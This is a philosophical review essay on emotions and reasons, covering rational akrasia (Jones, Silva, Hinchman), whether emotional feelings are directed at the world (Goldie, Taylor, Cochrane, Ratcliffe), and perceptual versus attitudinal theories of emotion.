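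Jones then argues that reason-responders are subject to a norm that does not depend on empirical support. To have a justification for doing one thing rather than another, a person must suppose that her best reasons favour it. So if she thinks of herself as guiding her actions by reasons, she is committed to guiding them by her best reasons. Jones calls this the commitment to rational guidance. When a person fails to meet it, she falls short of being the kind of agent she takes herself to be.

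The argument is about how people conceive of themselves, and Jones admits that they could be wrong about themselves. She mentions research suggesting that shoppers who ignore the special display will almost certainly take the cereal on the top shelf at the end of the aisle. When she read this, her own brand was there, though she would have said she bought it for the fibre.

Jones gives two reasons for keeping the self-conception anyway. First, people who try to respond to reasons will probably track them better, unless they are very stupid or very unlucky. Second, this kind of agency is valuable in itself. Naturalists want to test claims like the first, and Jones offers a bet on it rather than evidence. The second reason doesn't depend on that bet, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that we have such agency.

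### The security guard's suspicions

The commitment to rational guidance can naturally be read as a commitment to follow one's best judgement, which Jones calls the *intellectualist* reading. On this reading, Emily violates the norm that defines her as a rational agent by acting against her best judgement, however badly she formed it. Jones compares this reading to thinking that a person's concern for someone shows only in what she says.

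On Jones's own reading, the commitment is to cultivating and exercising habits of monitoring one's emotions, perceptions and reasoning. Which habits work is an empirical question. Jones cites evidence that knowing when to trust your own judgement, or other people's, depends partly on empathy, so the habits need not all be intellectual. A judgement has authority only if it comes from reasoning that the agent keeps under review; being the agent's verdict on what is best is not enough.

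The three views differ most clearly over actions that leave no time for thought. Jones imagines being a security guard who acts at once on feelings of suspicion. According to the intellectualist, the guard guides these actions by reasons only if she has already considered her record at spotting suspicious behaviour and the disadvantages of stopping to deliberate, and adopted a policy of acting on her suspicions. Arpaly requires only that the suspicion come from a reliable mechanism. Jones asks whether the guard would stop relying on her suspicions if it were reasonable for her to believe that they were unreliable. She may never have thought about their reliability, and if her suspicions are good she may never have cause to. Jones calls this sort of guidance "virtual" because it consists in what the guard would do if things were different.

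The differences are easiest to see if we hold the reliability of the suspicions fixed and vary the guard.

| A guard whose suspicions are in fact reliable | Intellectualist | Arpaly | Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has adopted a considered policy of acting on them, and would drop it if her record looked bad | Rationally guided | Rational | Rationally guided |
| She has no policy, but would stop if her record looked bad | Not rationally guided | Rational | Rationally guided |
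| She has no policy and carries on despite good but misleading evidence that her record is bad | Not rationally guided | Rational | Not rationally guided |

Jones's main argument against Arpaly is the case of the guard who ignores the evidence. Suppose the guard's supervisor shows her figures suggesting that the people she stops are no more likely than anyone else to be stealing. The figures contain an error she cannot know about. If she ignores them and keeps stopping people, she will still catch thieves, but she will be acting irresponsibly. This seems right, and it shows that reliability is not enough. The case of the guard without a policy is a good argument against the intellectualist. Hardly anyone adopts policies about when to act on fear or affection, and it would be odd to conclude that people are hardly ever guided by reasons when they act on these emotions.

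Other defenders of emotion have adopted similar views. Tappolet, for example, asks for "standby control". On her account, a person who acts on an emotion responds to reasons if her habits are tuned well enough that she would not have acted on it if she had reason to believe it was misleading her. She does not have to deliberate when she has no reason to distrust the emotion. Goldie likewise asks for habits of thought that make doubts arise when they should and only then. The hiker probably has standby control. If her companion pointed out that the bear was a wooden carving, she would come back down from the rocks, perhaps with her heart still racing.

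### When akrasia might be rational

Jones uses this account to argue that akrasia can be fully rational if two conditions are met. First, the action comes from a subsystem, such as the person's anger, that tracks reasons *because* the person has responded to reasons. The person might have trained her anger over the years, or found it reliable as it was and left it alone while being ready to step in. Second, the person would have distrusted her best judgement if her self-monitoring had been working properly.

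Jones's example is a woman who decides not to raise a certain topic at a meeting but then, out of feminist anger, raises it anyway. Thinking about it afterwards, she realises that she had decided to keep quiet out of cowardice. She had not soberly considered whether to use her limited credibility on this fight or save it for another. Jones says that in a case like this, the akratic action can express the woman's commitment to rational guidance better than silence would have.

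Jones still thinks that most akratic actions are irrational, and that people have no special insight into whether their own are exceptions. Someone committed to acting for reasons will feel uneasy about acting against her judgement and want to think it over. Jones also points out that emotions often prevent akrasia. We frequently fail to do what we think we should because we cannot summon the compassion or anger to do it.

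Emily and Huck probably do not meet Jones's conditions. Emily's restlessness was accurate, but nothing in the story suggests that she had made it accurate or was ready to correct it. Huck's sympathy for Jim came from living alongside him and owed little to reflection. He acted on that sympathy even when his conscience gave him what he took to be a reason to distrust it. So Jones's account probably vindicates the woman at the meeting but not Emily and Huck, whose stories made rational akrasia seem plausible. Jones could accept this and say that Huck acted well without acting rationally. We admire Huck for caring about Jim, and that admiration has little to do with his self-management.

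### Does self-monitoring have to work and fail at once?

Silva (2022), in *Emotions and their Reasons*, argues that views like those of Jones and Tappolet leave no room for rational akrasia. She attributes to them the shared claim that an agent who acts on an emotion responds to reasons only if the agent would not have trusted the emotion had there been reason to believe it was failing to track reasons.

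Silva first argues that Jones's two conditions conflict. The woman's anger responds to reasons only if her self-monitoring works well. But if it had been working well, she would not have accepted a cowardly judgement about what to do. So her self-monitoring must be both working well and not working well. Silva thinks this is impossible because self-monitoring dispositions belong to the whole agent, and in a given situation they either function well or do not.

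Jones can answer this argument by separating the regulation of emotions from the regulation of judgements. She describes self-monitoring as involving many different dispositions, some of which can fail while others work. The woman at the meeting may have spent years learning when her anger is justified. Perhaps she has apologised for unfair outbursts, and has noticed that when a certain kind of remark makes her angry, other women in the room usually heard it the same way. Yet she may never have noticed that she calls herself "strategic" whenever she is frightened. Her anger would then be well regulated, but her decision badly regulated. Jones also says that "because" sometimes refers to how the agent first shaped an emotion and sometimes to how she keeps it in place, so a lapse this afternoon does not undo the work the woman did on her anger ten years ago.

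Silva's second argument is harder to answer. Epistemologists distinguish *rebutting defeaters*, which are reasons to believe the opposite of something, from *undercutting defeaters*, which are reasons to distrust the source of a belief, such as the news about the tinted lenses. Silva argues that in cases of akrasia, the agent's judgement is a rebutting defeater for her emotion. The woman thinks she should keep quiet, so she has at least some reason to think that the anger motivating her to speak is not tracking her reasons.

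If this conflict does not prompt her to deliberate, her self-monitoring has missed it, so her anger was not responsive to reasons after all. If she does deliberate, she may change her mind and no longer be akratic, or she may stick to her judgement and speak up regardless, which is ordinary irrational akrasia. Silva makes the same argument about outlaw emotions, which conflict with a person's whole outlook. In her view, such emotions are responsive to reasons because there is a reason for the emotion itself, whether or not the agent can reflect on it.

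According to Silva, Tappolet replies that the judgements in these cases are unjustified and so give no proper reason to doubt the emotion. Silva answers that it isn't clear that they are unjustified, or that a belief has to be justified to count as a defeater. Whether they are unjustified seems to depend on the case. The woman's decision to keep quiet was a poorly supported rationalisation, whereas nearly every adult Huck had met supported his view of slavery.

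Silva's other point is a serious problem for Jones. A guard might become convinced, without evidence, that her suspicions are worthless, yet keep acting on them. Her conviction is unjustified, but something is still wrong with the way she is running her life, because she is doing what she thinks she has reason not to do. The same is true of the woman who speaks up while thinking she should be silent.

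The separation of anger from judgement gives Jones part of what she wants, because it explains how the woman can deserve credit for her anger. It doesn't show that when she spoke she was guiding herself by her best reasons, understood as such, because at that moment she thought her best reasons favoured silence. Similarly, someone who installs a good smoke alarm and tests it every month deserves credit when it wakes the family, even though she was asleep when it went off.

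### Changing the judgement to fit the feeling

Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, accepts that it is never rational simply to remain akratic. He thinks Jones overlooks a consequence of her own emphasis on self-monitoring. An agent who monitors herself cannot just presume that her feelings track reasons better than her judgement does, so she has to reconsider the judgement. According to Hinchman, if she finds an action unthinkable even though she judges it best, this is something she must deliberate about as well as an obstacle to acting.

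His proposal relies on a distinction between two readings of the rule against akrasia. Applied to Emily, they are as follows.

- **Narrow scope:** if Emily judges that she ought to stay, then rationality requires her to intend to stay.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that, if Emily judges that she ought to stay, she intends to stay.

On the narrow reading, Emily's judgement creates a requirement to intend to stay, however foolish the judgement is. The philosopher John Broome objects that people could then acquire an obligation to pursue a foolish end just by judging that they ought to. On the wide reading, Emily must only avoid making the judgement while lacking the intention, so she can comply by forming the intention or by giving up the judgement. Hinchman says that Arpaly overlooks the second option. Arpaly takes the judgement as given and asks whether Emily does better to follow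 it or to flout it.

Hinchman adds an account of how someone can rationally give up a judgement without having found a mistake in it. Suppose you conclude that you should invite a new romantic interest away for the weekend, and that you should call right now. You reach for the phone, then pull back. If you are only afraid, giving in to the fear would be cowardly. But you may instead sense that you are not a good judge of the matter at the moment. You are briefly akratic, since you still think you ought to call. Your self-doubt then leads you to reconsider your reasons, and in reopening the question you drop your judgement.

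This fits Emily's later view that her mistake was to hold on to her conviction for so long. Each time she reviewed it, she had a chance to let her unhappiness count against it. But Hinchman's proposal doesn't cover her departure, because she leaves while still believing that she ought to stay. He discusses people who fail to intend what they judge best, and he sets aside people who go further and intend something they judge they should not do.

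A change of mind can also be a rationalisation. A man who has resolved to stop drinking may pour himself a whisky and decide that the resolution was a bad idea. His judgement and his action now agree, but he has not become more rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison McIntyre argues that it is usually better to give in while still recognising your reasons not to than to talk yourself out of them. Hinchman would say that the drinker's change of mind is not reasonable self-mistrust. That is plausible, but he only partly describes the structure of the norms that would separate rationalisation from reasonable self-mistrust, so it is hard to say how he would classify a borderline case.

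Hinchman allows that a person can resolve the conflict well and still fail to track her reasons. He imagines a Bizarro Huck who judges that he ought to help Jim escape, cannot bring himself to disregard the law, and abandons the judgement. From his own point of view, Bizarro Huck may have good grounds for mistrusting a judgement that seems rash. He has managed himself well but reached the wrong answer. Emily tracked her reasons despite managing herself badly. A full account of acting well on emotion would have to explain how someone can both track her reasons and manage herself well, and preferably how one helps the other.

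### Seeing the danger as a reason

The guard, the hiker and most other people who act on emotion do not disagree with what they are doing, but they have not judged that they should do it either. To be reason-responders by Jones's definition, they must understand their reasons as reasons, and it is not obvious how they can do that without making a judgement.

One answer is that the judgement can be hypothetical. Döring (2010) required that the person's judgement would authorise the action. The hiker meets this requirement because, if someone stopped her halfway through the gap in the rocks and asked whether she ought to be climbing through it, she would say yes. Huck, whose judgement condemned what he did, does not meet it, and neither does Emily on the day she left.

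Döring's requirement sorts these cases sensibly, but the fact that the hiker would approve of her action if asked doesn't explain how she was aware of her reason while climbing. The mountaineer who cannot make her legs go on may also turn out to approve. If an avalanche expert explained the state of the snow to her, she would agree at once that she ought to have turned back, but this would not show that she had turned back for that reason. Döring could reply that the approval has to come from what the person already knows, which would exclude the mountaineer. Even so, the hiker's approval would still be something she could have given but did not.

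Carman's *Emotionally guiding our actions* appeals instead to what the person cares about. In her sense, caring about something means having a lasting concern for it that shows in patterns of feeling, attention and action. The hiker cares about staying alive and unhurt, so she is afraid when the bear appears, and she would be relieved if it wandered off and dismayed if the gap in the rocks turned out too narrow. Carman argues that this concern lets the hiker see the danger as a reason to get away without also believing that it is one.

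The man with the urge to turn on radios is drawn to each radio as strongly as the hiker is drawn to the gap in the rocks. But nothing the man cares about is at stake, so a silent radio does not strike him as giving him any reason to turn it on.

Carman's proposal suggests two questions about the consideration that an emotion picks out when someone acts on it. Is the person aware of that consideration as a *pro tanto* reason for the action? And is she aware of it as the reason for which she should act?

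For the hiker who climbs through the rocks, the answer to both questions is yes. She sees the danger as a reason to get away and, with nothing else to weigh against it, as the reason to act on. If her child were closer to the bear than she was, she would still see the danger to herself as a reason to leave, but not as the reason to act on. She could run towards the bear while still afraid. For her first jump, the answer to both questions is no, because it was over before she was aware of any reason. Both answers are also no for the mountaineer who has no idea why her legs have stopped.

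Emily is a harder case. Her feelings respond to the poor fit between her and the programme, but she does not know this. She knows only that she is restless and sad. The answer to the first question might be yes if, on a generous reading, she cares about doing work that suits her and an afternoon in the laboratory strikes her as dreary in a way that seems to count against staying. But this reading is hard to reconcile with her view that the feelings are groundless. The answer to the second question is surely no, since she thinks she should stay and cannot explain why she is leaving. The poor fit was a normative reason for her to go, and it helps to explain why she went, but she did not act for that reason. When she later says that she quit because the programme was wrong for her, she is right about the cause and the justification, but she also credits herself with an insight she did not have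 when she quit.

Huck has a stronger claim than Emily to be acting for a reason. He knows that Jim is in danger of being caught, he cares about Jim, and he can see that a lie will protect him. Jim's danger plausibly strikes him as a reason to lie, even though he would deny that it is a good enough one. So he can answer yes to the first question, but not to the second as long as he thinks he is doing wrong. The woman at the meeting is probably in the same position when she starts to speak. She is aware that the topic matters and ought to come up, and her mistake was to decide that she should not be the one to raise it. This description fits her better than the comparison with a smoke alarm, because she acts in light of a real reason, though she doesn't think it is her best one.

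Carman therefore places this awareness between tracking a reason and judging that one ought to act on it. One difficulty is saying what the awareness amounts to. A dog that guards her puppies also shows a lasting pattern of feeling, attention and action, and Jones would class her as a reason-tracker. If caring by itself allows a creature to see considerations as reasons, then the dog sees them too, and Jones's distinction between trackers and responders disappears. One could keep the distinction by saying that caring does this only in creatures that can also ask whether a reason is a good one, as the hiker can even if she has no time to do so now. But then seeing considerations as reasons again depends partly on the capacity for reflection, and caring explains less than it first seemed to.

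A person can also care deeply and see reasons where there are none. A jealous man cares about his partner, and her coming home late strikes him as a reason to search her phone. He can answer yes to both of Carman's questions, but his jealousy hasn't tracked a real reason, so caring can supplement tracking but cannot replace it.

In this paper, Carman accepts that emotions can pick out considerations that really are reasons for action, and asks how a person can then guide herself by them. She answers that the hiker's fear picks out the danger, and the hiker's caring enables her to treat the danger as a reason. The unpleasant feeling of fear plays no separate role in this explanation. Carman's later doubts about tracking begin with that feeling, and with the claim that it is itself directed at the bear.

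## The view that emotional feelings are directed at the world

When the hiker meets the bear, she feels her heart pounding and feels afraid of the bear. Goldie calls the first a bodily feeling, which is about her heart, and the second a "feeling towards", which is about the bear.

### Bodily feelings and feelings towards

People can learn a good deal from bodily feelings. Goldie (2004), in *Thinking about Feeling*, gives the example of waking in the night with a racing heart and the hairs on the back of your neck standing up. This gives you some reason to think you are afraid, and therefore some reason to think something frightening is nearby. Similarly, if you feel cold, you have some reason to think the heating has gone off, although you may just be getting flu.

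Such inferences can go wrong at the first step, since a red face may come from a warm room rather than embarrassment. Even when they are correct, they don't identify the emotion's object. You can learn from the hairs rising on your neck that something frightening is nearby, but not that it is a burglar.

A feeling towards needs no such inference. Suppose you are at a conference and a new speaker begins. Your fingers drum, your jaw tightens, and a friend passes you a note to ask what is irritating you. You notice only then that you are irritated. Goldie says you had feelings of irritation towards the speaker all along, but your attention was on the speaker, not yourself. He thinks dogs and toddlers have such feelings too, because having them doesn't require a capacity for self-reflection.

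Goldie rejects what he calls the *add-on* view, that an emotion is a thought or desire with a feeling attached, where the feeling is not itself about the emotion's object. He argues that "intentionality and phenomenology are inextricably linked", where intentionality means being about something and phenomenology means what an experience is like. If he is right, we cannot fully describe what the hiker's fear is about without describing part of how it feels.

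A feeling that is directed at something can also mislead people about it, and Goldie thinks this happens systematically. People in the grip of an emotion look for reasons that would justify it. In *The Winter's Tale*, Leontes becomes jealous of his wife without cause. He then counts a trusted friend's disappearance as further proof and rejects an oracle that declares her innocent. Jealousy needs an object to track infidelity, but having one doesn't make it reliable, so someone can accept that feelings are directed at the world without being optimistic about tracking.

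### Irene on the ice

Goldie's main argument against the add-on view takes a famous thought experiment that the philosopher Frank Jackson used against materialism and applies it to feelings. In Jackson's version, Mary is a colour scientist who has spent her whole life in a colourless room. She has learned everything about the physics of colour and about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a red rose, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red.

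His counterpart to Mary is Irene, an "icy-cool ice-scientist" whose upbringing was so sheltered that she has never felt fear. She knows all the ways people come to harm on ice and how frightened people typically behave. One day she is out on the ice and feels afraid for the first time. Blaiklock (2023), in a doctoral thesis on emotion and evaluative concepts, examines the example closely.

1. Before she has ever felt fear, Irene can correctly judge that the ice is dangerous, by which she means that it merits fear.
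2. When she first feels fear, she learns what it is like, and so she can think about fear in a new way.
3. Since dangerous things are things that merit fear, she can now think about danger in a new way as well.
4. So when she is afraid and thinks "that ice is dangerous", her thought has a different content from the thought she used to express in the same words.
5. So her fear is not just her old thought with a feeling added to it.

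Goldie compares the change to seeing a face in the moon. When someone suddenly sees the face, the whole surface looks different to her, so she has not added one more item to what she saw before.

The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth does not follow in the way Goldie needs. Irene's story contrasts someone who has never been afraid with someone who has, but the add-on view concerns the difference between being afraid and being calm. Most calm people have been afraid before. A ranger who sits at her desk reading about a dangerous bear may have run from several bears. According to the third step, she already has the richer way of thinking about danger, and she uses it as she reads without feeling any fear. So this way of thinking cannot be what distinguishes her from the frightened hiker.

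According to Blaiklock, the mistake is to confuse coming to understand a concept with using it. Blaiklock quotes the philosopher Michael Brady, who makes a related point. The ranger thinks the bear merits a feeling she has had in the past, and the hiker thinks it merits a feeling she is having now. It is hard to see why this difference should affect how their thoughts represent the bear.

Even Irene may have learned less than Goldie suggests. She already knew that fear feels like something, and now she has learned what it feels like. Blaiklock points out that if fear had felt the way shame does, Goldie could have told the same story about that feeling. If a different feeling would fit the story equally well, the argument gives us no reason to think that the feeling of fear is inseparable from the thought of danger.

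Blaiklock also asks what Irene's first fear enables her to do. Once Mary has seen red, she can recognise red things by looking and will rarely need her instruments. Irene can pick out some dangers by being afraid of them, but fear is less reliable than colour vision, so she will still need what she knows about ice. She is a little like Harriet, Blaiklock's materials scientist, who has read everything about gold and then sees some for the first time. Harriet learns what gold looks like, but many other things look like gold, so she still has to rely on what she has read. Blaiklock concludes that feeling fear matters more to understanding danger than seeing gold does to understanding gold, but less than seeing red does to understanding red.

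Even if Irene comes to grasp more concretely *why* dangerous things merit fear, she would presumably keep that insight once she was safely off the ice, so it would not separate fear from calm thought either. The example therefore doesn't establish that emotional feelings are directed at the world, though they may be. Blaiklock still finds it plausible that feeling and directedness are linked, but the case for the link then depends mostly on how emotions seem to the people who have them.

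### Can a feeling in the gut be about a spider?

Goldie's division creates a difficulty about bodily feelings. A grieving person feels a pang in the breastbone, but it seems to be a pang *for* the person who has died. Goldie proposed that bodily feelings "borrow", by an association of ideas, an object from the "feelings towards" that accompany them.

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Affective Perception*, Taylor (2010) argues that this explains too little. If the pang merely accompanies feelings about the dead person, it may come to seem to be about her when it is really about the chest. Taylor also thinks Goldie was wrong to assume that bodily feelings need to borrow anything. In his view, the bodily feelings typical of fear, disgust and similar emotions are themselves perceptions of things outside the body.

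Taylor models emotional feelings on touch, following the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe. When the hiker grips a rock, she feels her hand and the rock in one experience, without inferring from the state of her palm that the rock is rough. According to Taylor, fear can be like this even though the feared thing is some distance away. In his example, John is afraid of a spider and feels an icy sensation in his gut and a tightness in his chest. Taylor claims that John could not fully describe how his gut feels without mentioning how scary the spider is, or how the spider appears to him without mentioning his gut.

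The comparison with touch shows that a feeling can be in the body and also about something else, but it is less helpful in explaining how John's feeling comes to be about the spider. The feeling in a hand varies with the shape and texture of the object it grips, whereas John's gut might feel much the same if he were afraid of a bear or an exam. Taylor can reply that the gut feeling is a perception of fearsomeness, which spiders, bears and exams may all share. But then something other than the gut feeling, probably John's eyesight, has to identify which thing is fearsome.

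Patients with blindsight have no conscious vision in part of their visual field. When researchers show them upsetting pictures there, some report an emotional feeling but cannot say what it is about. Cochrane (2017), in *The Double Intentionality of Emotional Experience*, compares these cases to moods. The cases suggest that a bodily feeling by itself gives a person at most the impression that something is wrong, as Goldie also thought about the hairs on the neck.

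Taylor's objection to Goldie can also be made against Taylor's own view. He argues that a pang's seeming to be about the dead person does not prove that it is. But John's inability to describe how his gut feels without mentioning the spider is also a fact about how things seem to John.

Some philosophers have tried to connect bodily feelings to the world by a chain of causes, without relying on how things seem to the person. In an essay in the collection he edited, Hatzimoysis examines a theory he calls *intentionalism*, on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. On this theory, the hiker's feeling represents her pounding heart, which in turn represents the bear that made it pound, so her feeling represents the bear.

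Hatzimoysis objects that being about something does not pass along a chain in this way. Processes in the water on the earth's surface cause clouds, so a scientist can treat clouds as carrying information about those processes. But someone who looks at dark clouds does not see the processes that caused them. He also argues that intentionalists have to split ordinary reports of emotion into two claims. "John feels angry with his neighbours" would have to mean that John perceives his blood boiling and, separately, is angry with his neighbours, so the anger itself would involve no feeling.

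These objections to the causal chain are strong, but they do not apply to every view on which feelings are directed at the world. Taylor does not need the chain, because he thinks the feeling is directly about the spider. Hatzimoysis himself says that people experience emotional engagement with a thing as a single state directed at that thing, but he objects that intentionalists cannot account for this.

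### The driver who did not notice his fear

Cochrane starts from Goldie's case of a driver who sees an out-of-control car coming towards him on the wrong side of the road. The driver swerves skilfully and stops, and only then notices his cold sweat, white knuckles and pumping heart. Looking back, he agrees that he was afraid while swerving, although he did not feel fear at the time.

Cochrane then supposes that the driver has a condition that prevents him from ever feeling what his body is doing. His body still reacts to the danger and helps him avoid it, so Cochrane thinks he is still afraid. Cochrane adds that the driver's conscious experience is still emotional, because much of the feel of fear lies in how the situation appears. For example, frightened people are describing the situation rather than their bodies when they say that everything slowed down or that the weapon filled their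 attention.

Bodily feelings can also occur without a particular object. Cochrane imagines a day on which someone takes your parking space, the coffee has run out, your computer crashes and you lose your wallet for half an hour. You deal with each problem and put it out of your mind, but come home feeling as if people had been pushing you about all day. You are not angry at anything, though the slightest provocation might enrage you. Cochrane proposes that such a feeling represents how the body is placed to deal with its surroundings. On his account, the hiker's fear has two contents. She is aware of the bear as a danger, and she feels in her body that she is ready to run.

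The original driver is good evidence that people can be afraid without noticing their bodies. The altered driver is weaker evidence, because Cochrane has to suppose that the oncoming car would loom in the same frightening way for someone who felt nothing in his body. The closest real case is the apprentice in James's postscript, who had lost nearly all sensation, but nobody asked him what his fear was like.

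Cochrane's account also makes it less clear what counts as a feeling. What Goldie calls a feeling towards the bear may mostly be how the bear looks to a frightened person. If so, Goldie and Cochrane may agree about the hiker's experience but differ over whether to call the looming of the bear a feeling.

### Grief and the meaning of "home"

Ratcliffe (2019), in *Emotional Intentionality*, suspects that much of this debate is about words. He argues that a judgement rich enough to be an emotion could equally well be called a feeling, and that a feeling rich enough to be an emotion could be called a judgement. He accepts that many bodily feelings are about the world, but he doesn't think this is what makes an experience emotional. As he writes his paper, for example, he experiences his keyboard and notes as mattering to him, but he is not in an emotional state.

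In his view, an emotion has two sides. One is directed at a particular thing, such as a charging bull or a death. The other is a disturbance in the background of habits, concerns and expectations a person normally takes for granted. He illustrates this with a memoir by Joyce Carol Oates, who found it strange that, without her husband, there would still be a home to take his belongings to. Her idea of "home" had included him. Her husband's death was a terrible fact that also unsettled the routines and assumptions she would have relied on to make sense of any fact.

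This is a perceptive account of grief, and it extends fairly well to the hiker. Before she saw the bear, the path was her way up the mountain, and now it is a place where she could be trapped. The account is harder to apply to the person drumming his fingers at the conference, whose world seems intact. Ratcliffe allows for such cases by saying the disturbance may be only potential. But if a potential disturbance is enough, his keyboard should count too, since he would be in some trouble if it broke. Disturbance may be typical of major emotions without being common to all emotions.

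Ratcliffe's account suggests another way an emotion could affect what someone does. If the hiker's fear changes how the whole path appears to her, it may affect which other considerations she notices and which actions occur to her, as well as adding the bear's danger to the considerations she already had.

### Feelings that are about nothing

Some philosophers deny that emotional feelings are directed at anything. In *The feeling theory of emotion and the object-directed emotions*, Whiting (2011) defends the feeling theory, on which emotions are simply feelings, against the familiar objection that emotions have objects and feelings do not.

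Someone who shares Whiting's view of feelings needs another explanation of why people say they are afraid of bears. Saying that the bear causes the feeling is not enough, because the cause of an emotion can differ from its object. If too much coffee makes a man irritable and he loses his temper over a harmless remark, the coffee helps cause his anger, but he is angry about the remark. A better suggestion is that the feeling comes with a thought or perception of the bear, and that "afraid of the bear" describes the two together. This resembles the add-on view, which the story of Irene does not refute, so it remains a possible explanation.

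In *Emotions Without Objects*, Shargel goes further and questions whether emotions need objects at all. Shargel notes that theorists rarely see a need to defend the claim that emotions need objects.

A second paper by Whiting, *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?*, criticizes perceptual theories such as Döring's. People always perceive in some particular way, such as by seeing or hearing. Whiting argues that people could not perceive value through any of the five senses or through feeling. This argument challenges Taylor, who tries to answer it with a comparison to touch. It has less force against Goldie, who thought of "feeling towards" as a special way of thinking of something.

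Goldie's view faces more trouble from the theory that all conscious experience is sensory. D'Angelo (2022), in *Emotional Experience and the Senses*, calls this theory *restrictivism* and argues against it. Suppose you think that your uncle's shoes don't go with his tie. A restrictivist says that you experience an image of the shoes and perhaps some words in your head, and that the thought itself adds nothing to your experience. By the same reasoning, the hiker's conscious fear would consist only of sensations, such as the sight of the bear and the feeling of her heart pounding.

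D'Angelo's first argument is that a century of research has failed to find distinctive sensory signs even of basic emotions, which suggests that most emotional states have none. Yet people in one of these states can sometimes know directly from the experience which emotion it is, so the experience must involve more than sensation. The second argument concerns *valence*, the positive or negative character of an emotion. D'Angelo argues that restrictivists must falsely deny that people feel valence.

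The first argument is suggestive but not conclusive. Restrictivists can include in their account what a person sees and hears, as well as what she feels in her body. The hiker could then recognise her fear partly from the sight of the bear, even if her heart would pound in the same way on a roller coaster. D'Angelo would have to show that this recognition is an inference and not direct knowledge.

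The dispute also has limited bearing on directedness, because an experience can be both sensory and about the world, as sight is. Taylor could accept restrictivism and still hold that John's gut feeling is about the spider. Goldie could not easily accept it, since he takes feeling towards to be a kind of thinking whose felt character is part of the thought. If D'Angelo is right, an obstacle to Goldie's view disappears, but a non-sensory feeling might still have no object.

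### How much agreement there is

In a 2023 paper, Carman describes a "growing consensus" that emotional feelings are themselves intentional. Ratcliffe similarly wrote in 2019 that the view that emotions have their own kind of felt intentionality "seems to be gaining in popularity". He listed Goldie, Döring, Helm, and Deonna and Teroni among those with largely complementary positions. In *Affective Engagement*, Pál-Wallin likewise argues that emotions are a distinctive way of engaging with the world that cannot be reduced to other kinds of state.

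These impressions and arguments come from people who hold the view, and nobody has polled the field. D'Angelo reports that most philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists accept restrictivism as the standard view. This is compatible with Carman's report, which describes a different group and a different claim, but it suggests that Goldie's "feeling towards" is still controversial outside the philosophy of emotion. The near consensus that Shargel describes is that *emotions* have objects, which supporters of the add-on view also accept.

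So specialists do seem to be moving away from the view that emotional feelings are like itches, which reveal at most the state of the body. But they disagree about whether feelings directed at the world are bodily, and about whether such feelings represent their objects as having value. Carman's problem for the tracking view does not depend on how many specialists accept that emotional feelings are directed, since it concerns what follows if they are.

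### What introspection can settle

People's reports of their own experience are good evidence about what a theory of emotion has to explain. The hiker would say that she feels afraid of the bear, and she would be puzzled if someone asked whether she meant the feeling or the thought. A theory on which she should notice a feeling and a separate thought would have trouble explaining her puzzlement.

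Supporters of the add-on view need not predict that, however, because two things that regularly occur together can seem like one. People experience a strawberry's flavour as a single sensation in the mouth, although much of it comes from smell, and they do not discover this by tasting more attentively. The hiker's fear could likewise seem to be a single feeling directed at the bear, even if it consists of a thought and a sensation.

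Taylor reports that when Goldie asked himself whether bodily feelings only seem to be about the world, he was tempted to answer both yes and no. In 2009 Goldie wrote that most feelings towards the world are not directed there "in isolation from the body", which blurs the line he had drawn between bodily feelings and feelings towards the world. Ordinary people are unlikely to see that line more clearly than he did by looking inwards.

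People can also be wrong about simpler matters. In another of Goldie's examples, you were very angry with a colleague for missing an important meeting. The next day he explained that his son had been rushed to hospital, and you forgave him. Much later you write him a reference, and it is less favourable than it would have been if he had come to the meeting. You ask yourself whether you have any feelings about him and sincerely answer no. If people can fail to notice that they are still angry, their reports about the inner structure of anger deserve some caution. Looking inwards may also change what they find. For example, a hiker who turns her attention to her fear attends less to the bear.

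Philosophers can argue that emotions are more than bodily sensations because emotions have a felt character that bodily sensations lack. But *The Irreducibility of Emotional Phenomenology* makes clear that they must then say what that character is. Saying that fear of a bear feels directed at the bear is a start, but people who think that the feeling only seems to be directed at the bear can say the same.

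Interviews with people who have lost nearly all bodily sensation could help with parts of the dispute. If they described their fears in the same terms as everyone else, Taylor would find it hard to maintain that the bodily feeling is what puts a person in touch with the fearsome thing. Cochrane and Goldie would have less to explain. But the interviews would not settle what the directed part of the experience contributes. The hiker would say that she feels afraid of the bear whether her feeling makes her aware that it is dangerous or is her response to a danger she is already aware of.

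## Whether an emotion perceives value or responds to it

The hiker's fear could relate to the bear's danger in two ways. She might become aware of the danger by being afraid, just as she becomes aware of the bear's colour by looking. Or she might already be aware of the danger and feel fear in response to it, just as someone might give thanks in response to a favour.

Perceptual theorists such as Döring and Tappolet hold that we perceive value through emotions. In an example from *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value*, a person perceives that a mountain landscape is sublime through her awe at it, rather than feeling awe because she has already perceived that it is sublime.

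### Asking people why they are afraid

One difficulty for the perceptual view comes from the way people question each other's emotions. Deonna and Teroni, in *The Emotions* (2012), point out that someone who asks "Why are you afraid of the dog?" wants to know your reasons. Nobody asks for your reasons for seeing a tree. If someone asks why you think there is a yellow station wagon in the street, you can normally settle the matter by saying you see one. But if someone asks why you think a remark was offensive, you can't settle it by saying you are angry, because they will want to know why you are angry.

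Being angry is more like slamming a door than like seeing a red object, in that we can ask a man why he is angry or why he slammed the door, and in either case we may conclude that he had no good reason.

Emotions and perceptions seem to differ in more than reliability. A perceptual theorist might reply that we ask for reasons for emotions only because emotions mislead us so often, and that if our eyes were as unreliable as our jealousy, we would ask people to defend what they saw. We probably would, but we would ask whether the light was good or whether they had their glasses on. These questions are about whether someone's eyesight was working, and she could answer them without giving a reason for seeing what she saw.

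### Putting the evaluation in the attitude

Deonna and Teroni think perceptual theorists are wrong to place danger in the content of fear. They distinguish the *content* of a mental state, which is what it is about, from the *attitude* someone takes towards that content. For example, John may believe that it will rain while Julianne doubts it. John's belief is correct only if it is true that it will rain, but he is thinking about rain, not truth. Truth matters here because he *believes* that it will rain. If he were only supposing it for the sake of argument, a dry day would not make him mistaken.

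Their *attitudinal theory* treats emotions the same way. Suppose a dog frightens Julianne and amuses John. Both emotions are about the dog, but they are different attitudes towards it. Fear is correct only if its object is dangerous, and amusement is correct only if its object is funny. Julianne experiences the dog as dangerous by fearing it, but danger is not part of what her fear is about.

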